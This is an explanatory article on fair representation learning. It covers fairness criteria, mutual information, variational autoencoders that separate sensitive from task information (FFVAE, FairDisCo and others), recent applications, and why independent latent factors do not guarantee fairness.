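# Separate latent factors for fair representation learning: the independence assumption and what happens when it fails

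## Background: sensitive attributes, learned codes and fairness criteria

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that transforms data about people before anyone trains a classifier on it. A model, usually a neural network, turns each person's record into a list of numbers that should be useful for prediction but reveal as little as possible about sex, ethnicity or other protected characteristics. Zemel and colleagues opened this line of work in 2013. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) quotes their aim, which was to "lose any information that can identify whether the person belongs to the protected ..." while keeping as much other information as possible. Some later methods put the sensitive information in a separate section of the list, which a user can delete. Deleting that section removes all the sensitive information without losing useful information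 only if the two are statistically independent, and in data about people they often are not.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, describe two examples of the bias that researchers in this field want to prevent. Amazon's experimental CV screener, in development from 2014, reportedly marked down CVs that contained terms like "women's". COMPAS is a score that nine US states have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

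### Why deleting a column fails

A lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The features X are the recorded information about the applicant, such as income and credit history. The target label Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. A classifier f uses the features to predict Y, and its prediction is $\hat{Y} = f(X)$. The sensitive attribute S (written A in much of the literature) is the group membership on which predictions should not depend. S can cover several characteristics, with one value for each combination of them.

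Removing S from the data rarely helps, because other features can stand in for it. In the United States, for example, a ZIP code reveals a lot about ethnicity. Features that are only weakly correlated with S can also predict it in combination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female at the time of writing. A single visit isn't enough to predict someone's gender, but a browsing history contains many such signals, and together they make gender fairly easy to predict. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features redundant encodings. A classifier that would have relied on S can use them instead and make nearly the same predictions.

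### A loan table and two fairness criteria

A made-up loan example illustrates the definitions. A lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group 1, 68 repay, and in group 0, 32 do.

| | Repays (Y = 1) | Defaults (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (S = 1) | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Group 0 (S = 0) | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision this means equal approval rates:

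$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0).$$

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides, and it is zero when parity holds. A perfect predictor, with $\hat{Y} = Y$ for every applicant, approves 68 people in group 1 and 32 in group 0, so its parity gap is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

Hardt, Price and Srebro object that parity rules out a predictor that makes no mistakes. They also repeat an objection from Dwork and colleagues that a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy parity as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. The *Classification* chapter reports the argument for parity that all groups have an equal claim to the resource, and adds that parity is also popular because it is mathematically convenient. The chapter also questions the use of Y, since agreement with recorded outcomes is a weak defence if those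 outcomes reflect past injustice.

Equalized odds is the alternative that Hardt and colleagues propose. Predictions must have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

For y = 1, the equation concerns the true positive rate, which here is the share of repayers the lender approves. For y = 0, it concerns the false positive rate, the share of defaulters the lender approves. The perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds despite its parity gap of 0.36.

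A predictor can fail both tests. Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, illustrate this with Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their example model predicts a high salary for 40% of the women and 70% of the men, a parity gap of 0.30. Among people who actually earn that much, it correctly identifies 50% of the women and 86% of the men.

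### Measuring dependence

The parity gap compares two approval rates. A learned list of numbers has no approval rate, so researchers need a measure of dependence that works for any pair of variables. The usual choice is mutual information:

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between how often two values occur together and how often they would if the variables were independent. It measures, in bits, the average drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

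In the loan table, a random applicant is a repayer from group 1 with probability 68/200 = 0.34, and a defaulter from group 0 with the same probability. The other two cells have probability 0.16 each. Independence would put 0.25 in every cell. Hence

$$I(S;Y) = 2\left(0.34 \log_2 \frac{0.34}{0.25} + 0.16 \log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.25}\right) \approx 0.096 \text{ bits}.$$

The groups are equally large, so S holds one bit, and learning whether an applicant repaid removes 0.096 bits, a little under a tenth of the uncertainty about the group. Even such a small amount of mutual information can be harmful. Someone who guesses "group 1" for every repayer and "group 0" for every defaulter will be right 68% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, and the parity gap is 0.36.

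Two variables may also be dependent overall and yet unrelated once a third is known. This is conditional independence, which the notation $U \perp V \mid W$ expresses, and it means that

$$P(U,V \mid W) = P(U \mid W)\,P(V \mid W)$$

for every value of W. The matching quantity is the conditional mutual information $I(U;V \mid W)$, the mutual information within each value of W, averaged over those values. It is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. Both fairness criteria fit this language. Demographic parity is $\hat{Y} \perp S$, and equalized odds is $\hat{Y} \perp S \mid Y$. For the perfect loan predictor, $I(\hat{Y};S)$ is 0.096 bits while $I(\hat{Y};S \mid Y)$ is zero.

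### Codes that many classifiers can share

A representation is the output of an encoder, a function that turns an input x into a vector z. This vector is the latent code, "latent" because it appears nowhere in the data. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) defines a representation as fair with respect to the sensitive attribute if the two are independent, $z \perp S$. Any prediction that someone computes from z alone then satisfies demographic parity. The reason is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality: no processing of z can add information about S, so

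$$I(g(z);S) \le I(z;S)$$

for every function g. If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left.

This makes the approach more attractive than repairing one classifier at a time. A bank could train a default model on the codes this year and a fraud model next year, and both would satisfy parity. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, stress that the later tasks need not be known when the encoder is trained. The guarantee no longer holds if the bank also gives the model other columns from the original data, or sets a different approval threshold for each group.

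A trusted regulator who may see S can also compute the codes and pass only those to the company that builds the classifiers. Cerrato and colleagues describe this arrangement and consider it the one advantage that remains unique to fair representations. They argue that neural codes are hard to interpret, that other methods do at least as well on tabular data, and that adjusting a finished classifier is provably optimal if the law permits the use of S at the moment of decision. Their case against using such codes for everything is fairly strong, and it leaves fair representations most useful when the codes are shared.

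In that setting the formal goal is to minimise $I(z;S)$ while keeping $I(z;Y)$ above some chosen level. In practice developers usually train the network on a weighted sum of two penalties, one for wrong predictions of Y and one for traces of S in the code. They then check the code by training new classifiers to predict S from z. If these do no better than guessing, that is some evidence that S is gone, though a stronger classifier might still find it. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that this difficulty matters particularly to regulators, because the benefit of a fair code depends on how thoroughly the encoder has removed the associations with S, and somebody has to certify this.

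There is also a theoretical reason to suspect that codes retain information about S. If a network contains no randomness and each of its layers sends different inputs to different outputs, the code still determines the input. It therefore keeps all of the input's information about S, so $I(z;S) = I(X;S)$. Cerrato and colleagues prove a version of this. To test whether it matters in practice, they ran automated searches for the best predictor of S from the codes of eight methods on six datasets. They conclude that methods without randomness or coarse rounding have serious trouble removing S, even where the codes look fair at first. The theorem assumes infinitely precise arithmetic and does not cover encoders that add noise. Some common network layers also merge inputs, and information that survives in principle may be hard to extract.

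### The variational autoencoder

Most methods that separate sensitive from task information build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has the best-known encoder that adds noise. In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder network compresses x into a code z, and a decoder network rebuilds x from z. As Kingma and Welling (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, a VAE also assumes that the data arose in two steps. First, a code z is drawn from a simple distribution $p(z)$, the prior. Then an observation x is drawn from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$, which the decoder computes. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1.

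Encoding means running this process backwards and asking which codes could have produced a given x. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, $p(z \mid x)$, but computing it takes an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach for a neural decoder. So the encoder supplies an approximation, $q(z \mid x)$. For each x it outputs a mean and a spread for every coordinate, and the code is a random draw from the Gaussian with those values. Training adjusts both networks to maximise, on average over the data,

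$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs x. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it is, up to a constant, the negative squared error between x and its reconstruction, scaled by that variance. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(q\|p)$, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. A coordinate that ignores x can match the prior and incur no penalty, but it carries no information about x, so the encoder incurs a penalty for any information a coordinate does carry. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the penalty also stops the encoder from shrinking its noise to zero, which would turn the VAE back into an ordinary autoencoder.

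The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the observation. The gap between the two is exactly $D_{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x))$, which measures the error of the encoder's approximation.

Fairness criteria concern whole populations, though, and $q(z \mid x)$ describes the code of a single person. The population's codes follow the aggregate posterior,

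$$q(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}(x)}[q(z \mid x)],$$

which is the distribution one gets by picking a person at random and then drawing that person's code. The difference is easy to miss. Most encoders draw the coordinates independently for each x, but if two coordinates both track income, they will be strongly dependent across the population.

Total correlation measures this second kind of dependence. For a code with parts $z_1, z_2, \dots$ it is

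$$TC(z) = D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

the divergence between the joint distribution of the parts and the product of their separate distributions. As *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (2018) notes, it is zero if and only if all the parts are independent. With only two parts it is the same thing as their mutual information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, find the name unfortunate, since the quantity registers dependence of any form. They also show that it was in the VAE all along. When the prior has independent coordinates, the average divergence penalty splits into three parts:

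$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\big[D_{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + TC(z) + \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

Averaged over the data, the KL term in the VAE objective is the sum of the information that a code carries about its input, the total correlation (which measures dependence between the code's coordinates), and the distance of each coordinate's own distribution from the prior. An unmodified VAE therefore already penalizes dependence between coordinates, whether or not the properties it has to encode are independent.

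Researchers call those properties factors of variation, such as the size of an object in a picture or the age of a person. A code is disentangled when each factor, or block of factors, has its own part of the code, and entangled when one part mixes several. Chen and colleagues remark that the definition is open to debate and that many people take statistical independence as a good starting point. However, a disentangled code can have parts that are not independent. For example, a code for the loan applicants that consists of two numbers, one equal to S and the other equal to Y, is disentangled because each factor has its own part, but the two numbers are dependent, with a total correlation of 0.096 bits. For codes with named parts, $z_Y$ will stand for the part with task information, $z_S$ for the sensitive part, $z_R$ for a part that the two share and $z_X$ for everything else.

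### Causal graphs

Every quantity so far is a property of an observed distribution. The *Classification* chapter points out that a difference in approval rates may come from a spiteful decision-maker or from an inequality that arose long before anyone applied, and that a criterion that uses only the joint distribution cannot, in general, distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires assumptions about causes.

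A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose group membership S affects income, for instance through discrimination at work, and income affects repayment Y, so the graph is S → income → Y. Income is a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. Income and Y are both descendants of S, which means they can be reached from S by following arrows. A common cause has arrows to two other variables and makes them dependent even if neither affects the other. It may affect the variables in a table like the one above without appearing in the table itself.

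An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. This differs from observing the value. Suppose one borrower in five loses a job, and only these people start shopping at discount stores and all of them, but nobody else, default. Among discount shoppers the default rate is 100%. But if a city closed its ordinary shops and sent everybody to discount stores, the default rate would stay at 20%, because job loss causes both the switch to discount stores and the defaults, and shopping has no effect on repayment. The standard notation is $P(\text{default} \mid \text{discount}) = 1$ for the observation and $P(\text{default} \mid do(\text{discount})) = 0.2$ for the intervention.

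In the loan data, repayment Y and group membership S share 0.096 bits of mutual information, whatever the cause. By the data-processing inequality, any code from which a classifier can predict Y without error must carry at least that much information about S, and deleting a sensitive part of the code does not change this. The question for all methods that separate the two kinds of information is how far a code can keep what predicts Y and drop what reveals S when the two overlap.

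## How an encoder separates sensitive from task information

Creager and colleagues designed the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), a variational autoencoder whose code has a removable sensitive part. During training it receives a person's non-sensitive features x and a list of yes-or-no sensitive attributes $S_1, S_2, \dots$, such as sex and whether the person is over 60. It does not receive the target Y, because they wanted one encoder to serve many later tasks, each with its own choice of attributes to protect. A bank could remove sex from the code for one task, and both sex and age for another, without retraining the encoder.

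For the same reason, the code has no $z_Y$. It consists of $z_S$, with one number $z_{S,j}$ for each sensitive attribute, and $z_X$, a vector for everything else, including whatever will later help to predict Y. The encoder reads only x, so a bank can use it after training without knowing anyone's sex or age. This helps because the law often restricts the collection of such data. For each x, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every coordinate of $z_X$, as in an ordinary VAE, and a single value without noise for each $z_{S,j}$.

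### The four terms of the objective

Training maximises, on average over the data,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_X,z_S \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z_X,z_S) + \alpha \log p(S \mid z_S)\big] - \gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z_X,z_S)\,\Big\|\,q(z_X)\prod_j q(z_{S,j})\Big) - D_{KL}\big(q(z_X,z_S \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_X)\,p(z_S)\big).$$

The reconstruction term, $\log p(x \mid z_X,z_S)$, is the same as in an ordinary VAE. Because the decoder receives both $z_X$ and $z_S$, it can still rebuild $x$ when $z_X$ omits sensitive information.

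The α term ties each number in $z_S$ to its attribute. A logistic function with no further parameters converts $z_{S,j}$ into a probability that $S_j = 1$, so a large positive value gives a probability near 1 and a large negative value gives one near 0. Without this term, the information about sex could end up anywhere in the code, and a user would not know what to delete.

The γ term is the total correlation between blocks, where $z_X$ is one block and each coordinate of $z_S$ is a separate block. Coordinates within $z_X$ may depend on each other, because no one will delete them individually. The last term pulls each person's code towards the prior, which is a standard Gaussian for $z_X$ and a uniform distribution for $z_S$.

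### Estimating total correlation with shuffled codes

The γ term contains the distribution of codes in the whole population, which is impractical to compute directly. Creager and colleagues use a method from FactorVAE, an earlier model by Kim and Mnih. They encode a batch of examples, then make a second, fake batch by shuffling each part of the code separately. A fake code might combine one person's $z_X$ with a second person's $z_{S,1}$ and a third person's $z_{S,2}$. Shuffling keeps the distribution of each part but removes the statistical dependence between parts.

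A second network, the adversary, learns to distinguish real codes from fake ones. If d is the probability that it assigns to "real", then for a perfectly trained adversary

$$\log\frac{d}{1-d} = \log\frac{q(z_X,z_S)}{q(z_X)\prod_j q(z_{S,j})},$$

and the average of the left-hand side over real codes is the total correlation. Updates alternate: the adversary gets better at spotting real codes, and the encoder changes so that real and shuffled codes look more alike.

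The loan table from the previous section shows how this affects dependent data. Suppose $z_X$ equals Y and $z_S$ equals S.

| Combination | Share of real codes | Share of shuffled codes | Best adversary's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer, group 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Defaulter, group 0 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Repayer, group 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Defaulter, group 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

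The average log-ratio over real codes is $0.68 \log_2(0.34/0.25) + 0.32 \log_2(0.16/0.25) \approx 0.096$ bits, the same figure as before. The encoder can bring the penalty to zero only by changing one of the two numbers until matching pairs are no more common among real codes than among shuffled ones. Because the α term rewards an accurate $z_S$, the penalty mostly pushes the encoder to change $z_X$, making it a less accurate record of who repays. This code has no separate part for information that belongs to both S and Y. The later methods FADES and CAD-VAE add a shared part, $z_R$, to hold it.

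The accuracy of the estimate depends on the adversary. In the table, even the best possible adversary is right only 59% of the time on an equal mix of real and shuffled codes, so a weaker one could easily miss the dependence and produce an estimate of total correlation near zero. Creager and colleagues accordingly say that chance-level performance by a "strong adversary" establishes independence. The adversary did not scale well to a large set of face photographs, so they used an estimator from Chen and colleagues instead.

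### Why deletion gives demographic parity

After training, the user deletes $z_S$ or overwrites it with random noise. Suppose the total correlation is zero, so that $I(z_X;z_S)=0$, and $z_S$ determines S without error. Then $I(z_X;S) \le I(z_X;z_S) = 0$ by the data-processing inequality, so every classifier that uses only $z_X$ satisfies demographic parity. With several attributes, the user can delete only the numbers that encode the relevant ones. Because the blocks are mutually independent, the rest of the code contains no information about the deleted attributes, alone or in combination, so parity holds for subgroups such as women over 60 as well as for women.

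Trained encoders meet neither condition exactly. The chain rule of information theory gives a bound for the realistic case:

$$I(z_X;S) \le I(z_X;z_S) + H(S \mid z_S),$$

where $H(S \mid z_S)$ is the uncertainty about S that remains once $z_S$ is known. The γ term reduces the first quantity on the right and the α term reduces the second, and leakage can come from either. Imagine that S is 1 whenever at least one of two independent coins lands heads, that $z_S$ records one coin and that $z_X$ records the other. The two parts are perfectly independent, yet after the deletion of $z_S$ the remaining coin still reveals a good deal about S.

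Independence enters this design in four places. The prior $p(z_X)\,p(z_S)$ encodes the assumption that sensitive characteristics arose independently of everything else in the data. The total-correlation penalty imposes the same independence on the codes of the actual population, whether or not it holds there. Shuffling creates an artificial population for comparison, in which group membership is unrelated to anything else about a person. Finally, the deletion step relies on the codes being independent, because removing $z_S$ removes the information about S only if $z_X$ holds none.

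### A test with correlated shapes and positions

Creager and colleagues tested the FFVAE on a modified version of DSprites, a set of some 700,000 small images, each with one white shape on a black background. In the original set, shape, scale, rotation and position vary independently, so an accurate prediction of position is automatically fair, with no parity gap between shapes. For their version, DSpritesUnfair, they sampled shape and horizontal position (XPosition) jointly so that the two are correlated. They also reduced every factor to two values, so shape, for instance, only distinguishes squares from ellipses and hearts. They trained the encoder with shape and scale as the sensitive attributes, then trained a classifier to predict XPosition from the code.

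The published sampling formula gives an idea of how unfair the data are. With shapes and positions numbered from zero, it puts over 90% of squares in the right half of the image but only a little over 60% of the other shapes, so a perfect classifier of XPosition has a parity gap of about 0.3. (Creager and colleagues call the correlation positive. The formula adds a term for shape to a term for position, which in fact makes the correlation negative, but the parity gap ignores the sign.)

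The researchers compared the FFVAE with three simpler models. The β-VAE multiplies the VAE's divergence penalty by a constant β, and FactorVAE penalises total correlation between all coordinates. Neither uses the labels for S during training, so they deleted the coordinate most correlated with the attribute. The third model was an FFVAE with γ set to zero, which uses the labels but doesn't penalise dependence between the parts.

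When the sensitive attribute was Scale, which is unrelated to XPosition, every model was accurate and had a small parity gap. When it was Shape, the FFVAE removed almost all of the gap and lost very little accuracy, while none of the baselines reduced the gap by more than about 0.05. For the combinations "Shape or Scale" and "Shape and Scale", the FFVAE matched or beat the baselines almost everywhere.

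This is a clear success on dependent data, but the task was fairly easy. By the same formula, squares make up only about 14% of the images, so changing roughly 4% of a perfect classifier's answers would equalise the rates. The unlabelled baselines were also disadvantaged because information about shape can spread over several coordinates, and the researchers deleted only one. The comparison supports using labels more strongly than it supports any particular penalty, although the poor result with γ = 0 suggests that labels alone aren't enough.

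Two further audits tested the code directly by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier on held-out data. In the predictiveness audit, the classifier predicts Shape from the number in $z_S$ assigned to it, so a low error is good. In the disentanglement audit, it predicts Shape from the rest of the code, so a high error is good. A larger α, which ties $z_S$ more strongly to the labels, improved both results, so it also helped remove Shape from the rest of the code.

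The disentanglement audit includes a baseline, the error of a classifier that predicts Shape from the other five true factors without seeing the image. This error reflects how strongly Shape depends on those factors in the data. With α = 0, the error from the reduced code was slightly above the baseline, and it rose further with larger α. If the code still recorded the other factors in full, a good enough classifier could at least match the baseline. An error above it therefore means that either the encoder has lost some information about those factors, presumably XPosition, or the audit's classifier was too weak to use the information in the code.

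Creager and colleagues also trained encoders on the correlated images and evaluated them on the original, balanced set, to separate dependence in the data from mixing in the code. They measured the mutual information gap, which is the difference between the information that the most and second most informative coordinates carry about a true factor, divided by that factor's entropy. The average gap rose with α. A larger γ helped when α was at least 300 but hurt when α was small, probably because training became unstable. They interpret the results as evidence that the codes are at least partly robust to interventions on S. On real data with several correlated attributes, the FFVAE's results were more mixed.

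### Orthogonal priors

Total correlation is hard to estimate, so several groups have looked for a substitute. In *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020) split the code into two parts, $z_Y$ and $z_S$, and train one classifier to predict Y from $z_Y$ and another to predict S from $z_S$. The two parts have different priors, which in two dimensions are Gaussians with orthogonal means, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The researchers call this orthogonality a "proxy for independence". They acknowledge that it is over-optimistic to assume the target and sensitive attribute are independent, but justify the assumption because they want a code that is independent of S.

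Orthogonal directions do not guarantee independence, which is a property of the joint distribution. The axes of a scatter plot are perpendicular even when its points lie close to a line. Giving $z_Y$ and $z_S$ prescribed distributions with orthogonal means does not guarantee independence either. Let (u, v) be a pair of standard Gaussian numbers that describe a person, and set $z_Y = (1,0)+(u,v)$ and $z_S = (0,1)+(u,v)$. Across the population, both parts have their prescribed distributions, yet each completely determines the other. Even zero correlation would not guarantee independence. If u takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, then u and u² are uncorrelated, although u² is a function of u.

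A separate penalty in this method works directly against leakage. It applies the classifier for S to $z_Y$ and rewards the encoder when the output is close to uniform, meaning 50% for each of two groups. This target is sensible if the groups are equally large, but in a dataset with 70% men, a well-calibrated classifier should predict a 70% chance of male for everyone when the code contains no information about sex. Sarhan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including census incomes with gender as S and face photographs with the direction of the light as S. They report the best results to date on three of the five and comparable results on the others.

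### Adversaries that predict the attribute

An adversary can also look for S itself, without any shuffling. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Variational Autoencoder for Disentanglement Learning*, describe a model (GVAE) that assigns one coordinate to a labelled attribute. An "excitation" term rewards the encoder if a classifier can predict the attribute from that coordinate. An "inhibition" term penalises it by

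$$\max_C\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_C(S \mid z_{\text{rest}})\big],$$

the success of the best classifier C that sees only the other coordinates. If C could be any function at all, the maximum would equal $I(S;z_{\text{rest}}) - H(S)$. The entropy $H(S)$ is a fixed property of the data, so lowering the penalty lowers the mutual information between S and the rest of the code.

This is more direct than the FFVAE in that the penalty targets $I(z_X;S)$, the information about S that remains after $z_S$ is deleted, and does not depend on how well $z_S$ captures S. Ding and colleagues used it for a different purpose, controlling generated images, for example by changing one coordinate to make a smiling face serious. A stronger classifier might still find S where C fails. Training two networks against each other can also be unstable. *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement*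 (2022) gives this instability as its reason for pushing the two parts apart with a contrastive loss instead.

### Distance covariance

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, do without an adversary and without a sensitive part. Their model, FairDisCo, gives S directly to the decoder, so the code z has no need to contain it. The generative model again draws z and S independently. The penalty is the squared distance between the actual joint distribution and the one that independence would produce:

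$$V^2(z,S) = \int \sum_s \big(p(z,s) - p(z)\,p(s)\big)^2\,dz.$$

$V^2$ is zero exactly when z and S are independent. In the loan table, each cell differs from 0.25 by 0.09, so a code equal to Y has $V^2 = 4 \times 0.09^2 = 0.0324$. For a VAE, the integral has an exact formula because each person's code is Gaussian, so each group's codes form a mixture of Gaussians. Computing it requires comparing every pair of people in a batch.

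Liu and colleagues call this quantity distance covariance. The usual definition, which *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) applies to fair representations, compares pairs of people and is large when pairs whose codes are far apart also tend to differ in S. Both versions detect nonlinear dependence, including that between u and u². The guarantee is weaker when the value is small but not zero. Liu and colleagues prove that mutual information is at least a constant times $V^2$, so a small $V^2$ does not by itself limit how large the mutual information can be.

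In the paper's experiments, FairDisCo came close to perfect parity, with accuracy up to 14.9% higher than the best competitor's. But its encoder takes S as an input along with x, so users need to know each person's group, which the FFVAE does not require. Like the other substitutes, FairDisCo changes only how the dependence is measured.

### The same design in 2025 and 2026

Wan and colleagues classify disentanglement as an implicit method, meaning one that cleans up a representation without optimising any measure of fairness. The fairness of the result therefore depends on the later task and the measure used, as recent applications confirm.

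Of these, *FairDRL-ST* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the most similar to the FFVAE. It forecasts demand for taxis and shared bikes in New York. It divides the city into cells and splits the code into a sensitive part, $z_S$, and a non-sensitive part, where S represents characteristics of an area's residents such as race or income. It estimates total correlation as FactorVAE does, trains one adversary so that $z_S$ can reproduce S, and penalises a second network's success at predicting S from the non-sensitive part. Both the decoder and the penalties use the true values of S, although the paper describes the method as unsupervised and free of demographic labels.

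The main fairness measure is the difference in predicted demand per head between advantaged and disadvantaged areas. For taxis, this gap was 24.45 in the forecasts and 114.76 in the recorded demand. For bikes, it was 32.16 in the forecasts and 79.84 in the recorded demand. The model's average error was close to that of the most accurate competitors. A forecast with a much smaller gap than the real one must be too low for advantaged areas, too high for disadvantaged ones, or both. A city may want this if poorer districts show little demand because they have few bike stations, and Zhao and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop. They also note that removing sensitive information probably discards some features that are useful for prediction. They do not try to separate demand that reflects past neglect from demand that differs for other reasons.

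In medical sound diagnosis, the "sensitive" part of the code can represent symptoms. *Disentangling Representation using Attributes-based Gaussian Estimation for Medical Sound Diagnosis* (Zhao, 2026) presents AGEDR, a VAE that detects COVID-19 in recordings of coughs. Of the 30 coordinates in its code, 6 represent the type of cough and 8 its severity. Training minimises an estimate of the mutual information between these 14 coordinates and the other 16. The classifier detected 99.00% of the COVID-19 samples with the whole code and 75.87% without the 14 symptom coordinates. Removing them also lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 95.50% to 84.02%, where 100% means every sick sample is ranked above every healthy one and 50% means the ranking is random.

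Zhao takes the drop as a sign that the separation worked. The drop is at least as good a sign that cough severity and type are informative about the disease, a dependence the paper does not discuss. The evidence for fairness is a two-dimensional plot in which the attributes form no visible clusters. This evidence is weak because the plot shows the full code, and a simple clustering algorithm recovered both attributes from the attribute vectors with 99.21% accuracy. AGEDR also involves no demographic attribute, so the experiment has little bearing on fairness between groups.

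Two chest X-ray systems from 2026 do address demographics. *Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the image patches that match a text description of the diagnosis, and trains an adversary to remove race and gender from them. It has no separate sensitive factor $z_S$ to delete. The task is to recognise images with no sign of disease. The fairness score is the lowest true positive rate in any group divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. On MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays, *Stride-Net* scored 0.870 across racial groups, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary network, and accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.805.

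The score for combinations of race and gender rose only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.705 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.460 to 0.466 on a second collection, CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the ratio between the lowest and highest accuracy across these groups worsened from 0.918 to 0.879. Rashid and colleagues do not report testing whether race is still predictable from the selected patches. They treat correlations between demographics and diagnosis as shortcuts that a model should not take, and do not consider that a disease may really be more common in one group.

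That possibility determines which kind of independence a medical code should have. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out that a code that is independent of S within each diagnosis guarantees equalized odds. Such a code is therefore compatible with an accurate diagnosis in that case, unlike a code that is independent of S overall.

Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, train a single encoder that feeds a disease part $z_Y$ and a demographic part $z_S$. The demographic part learns age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers discard it after training. They use two penalties to separate the parts. The first removes linear correlation between them separately among patients with and without the disease, expressly to avoid penalising differences between the sick and the healthy.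 The second applies distance correlation, a normalised form of distance covariance, to the whole batch. If a disease is more common among older patients, this second penalty also acts on the dependence that comes from the disease itself. The paper does not discuss this conflict, or differences in prevalence generally.

The evaluation covered four diagnostic tasks and 34,809 CheXpert images, with eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The equalized-odds gap was 15.41% with ordinary training and 10.86% with the method, while AUC fell only from 83.80% to 83.36%. Without the two decorrelation penalties the gap was 17.72%, so the penalties contributed to the reduction.

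They fell far short of removing the sensitive information. A new classifier could still predict a patient's sex from the disease part with 82.50% accuracy, against 86.22% after ordinary training. For age the figures were 69.43% and 72.32%, and for ethnicity 59.35% and 62.00%. Sun and colleagues also introduce a measure that compares the geometry of the disease part with that of a purely demographic code, and by this measure the reduction was 59.04%. Both results can hold because a code can lose most of its visible grouping by sex while a trained classifier can still predict sex from it.

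*FairREAD* (2024), by contrast, removes demographic information from the image code and then fuses it back in for the diagnosis. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, its equalized-odds gap was 19.44%, larger than that of ordinary training.

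## What independent factors guarantee, and what they do not

The encoders in the previous section push the parts of a code towards independence even when S and Y are dependent in the data. Their easiest case is when S and Y are independent, for instance because exactly half the applicants in each group repay. A perfect predictor then has no parity gap, but Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* that a good but imperfect classifier is not guaranteed to be fair.

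A classifier receives only an observation x that depends on both Y and S, so the causal graph is S → x ← Y. Even when Y and S are independent, they usually become dependent once x is known, because x is their common effect. For example, if a car fails to start and its tank turns out to be full, a flat battery becomes more likely, even though fuel level and battery charge are unrelated.

### A counterexample with two coins

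The proof uses a small example in which Y and S are each 0 or 1, and the observation x = min(Y, S) is 1 only if both are 1. For instance, x could represent a credit file that shows a good record only for reliable borrowers (Y = 1) from a group to which banks used to lend (S = 1), and is empty for everyone else. If Y and S are independent fair coin flips, the four combinations of Y and S are equally likely.

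| Y | S | x | Probability of the case | $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Three of the cases have an empty file, and one of those three is a reliable borrower, so the probability that a borrower with an empty file is reliable is 1/3. The classifier in the proof is perfect in the sense that it predicts Y = 1 with the true probability given x. In group 0 every file is empty, so it predicts Y = 1 with probability 1/3. In group 1 half the files contain a good record and the rest are empty, so the probability is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3. The parity gap is 1/3, although half of each group is reliable.

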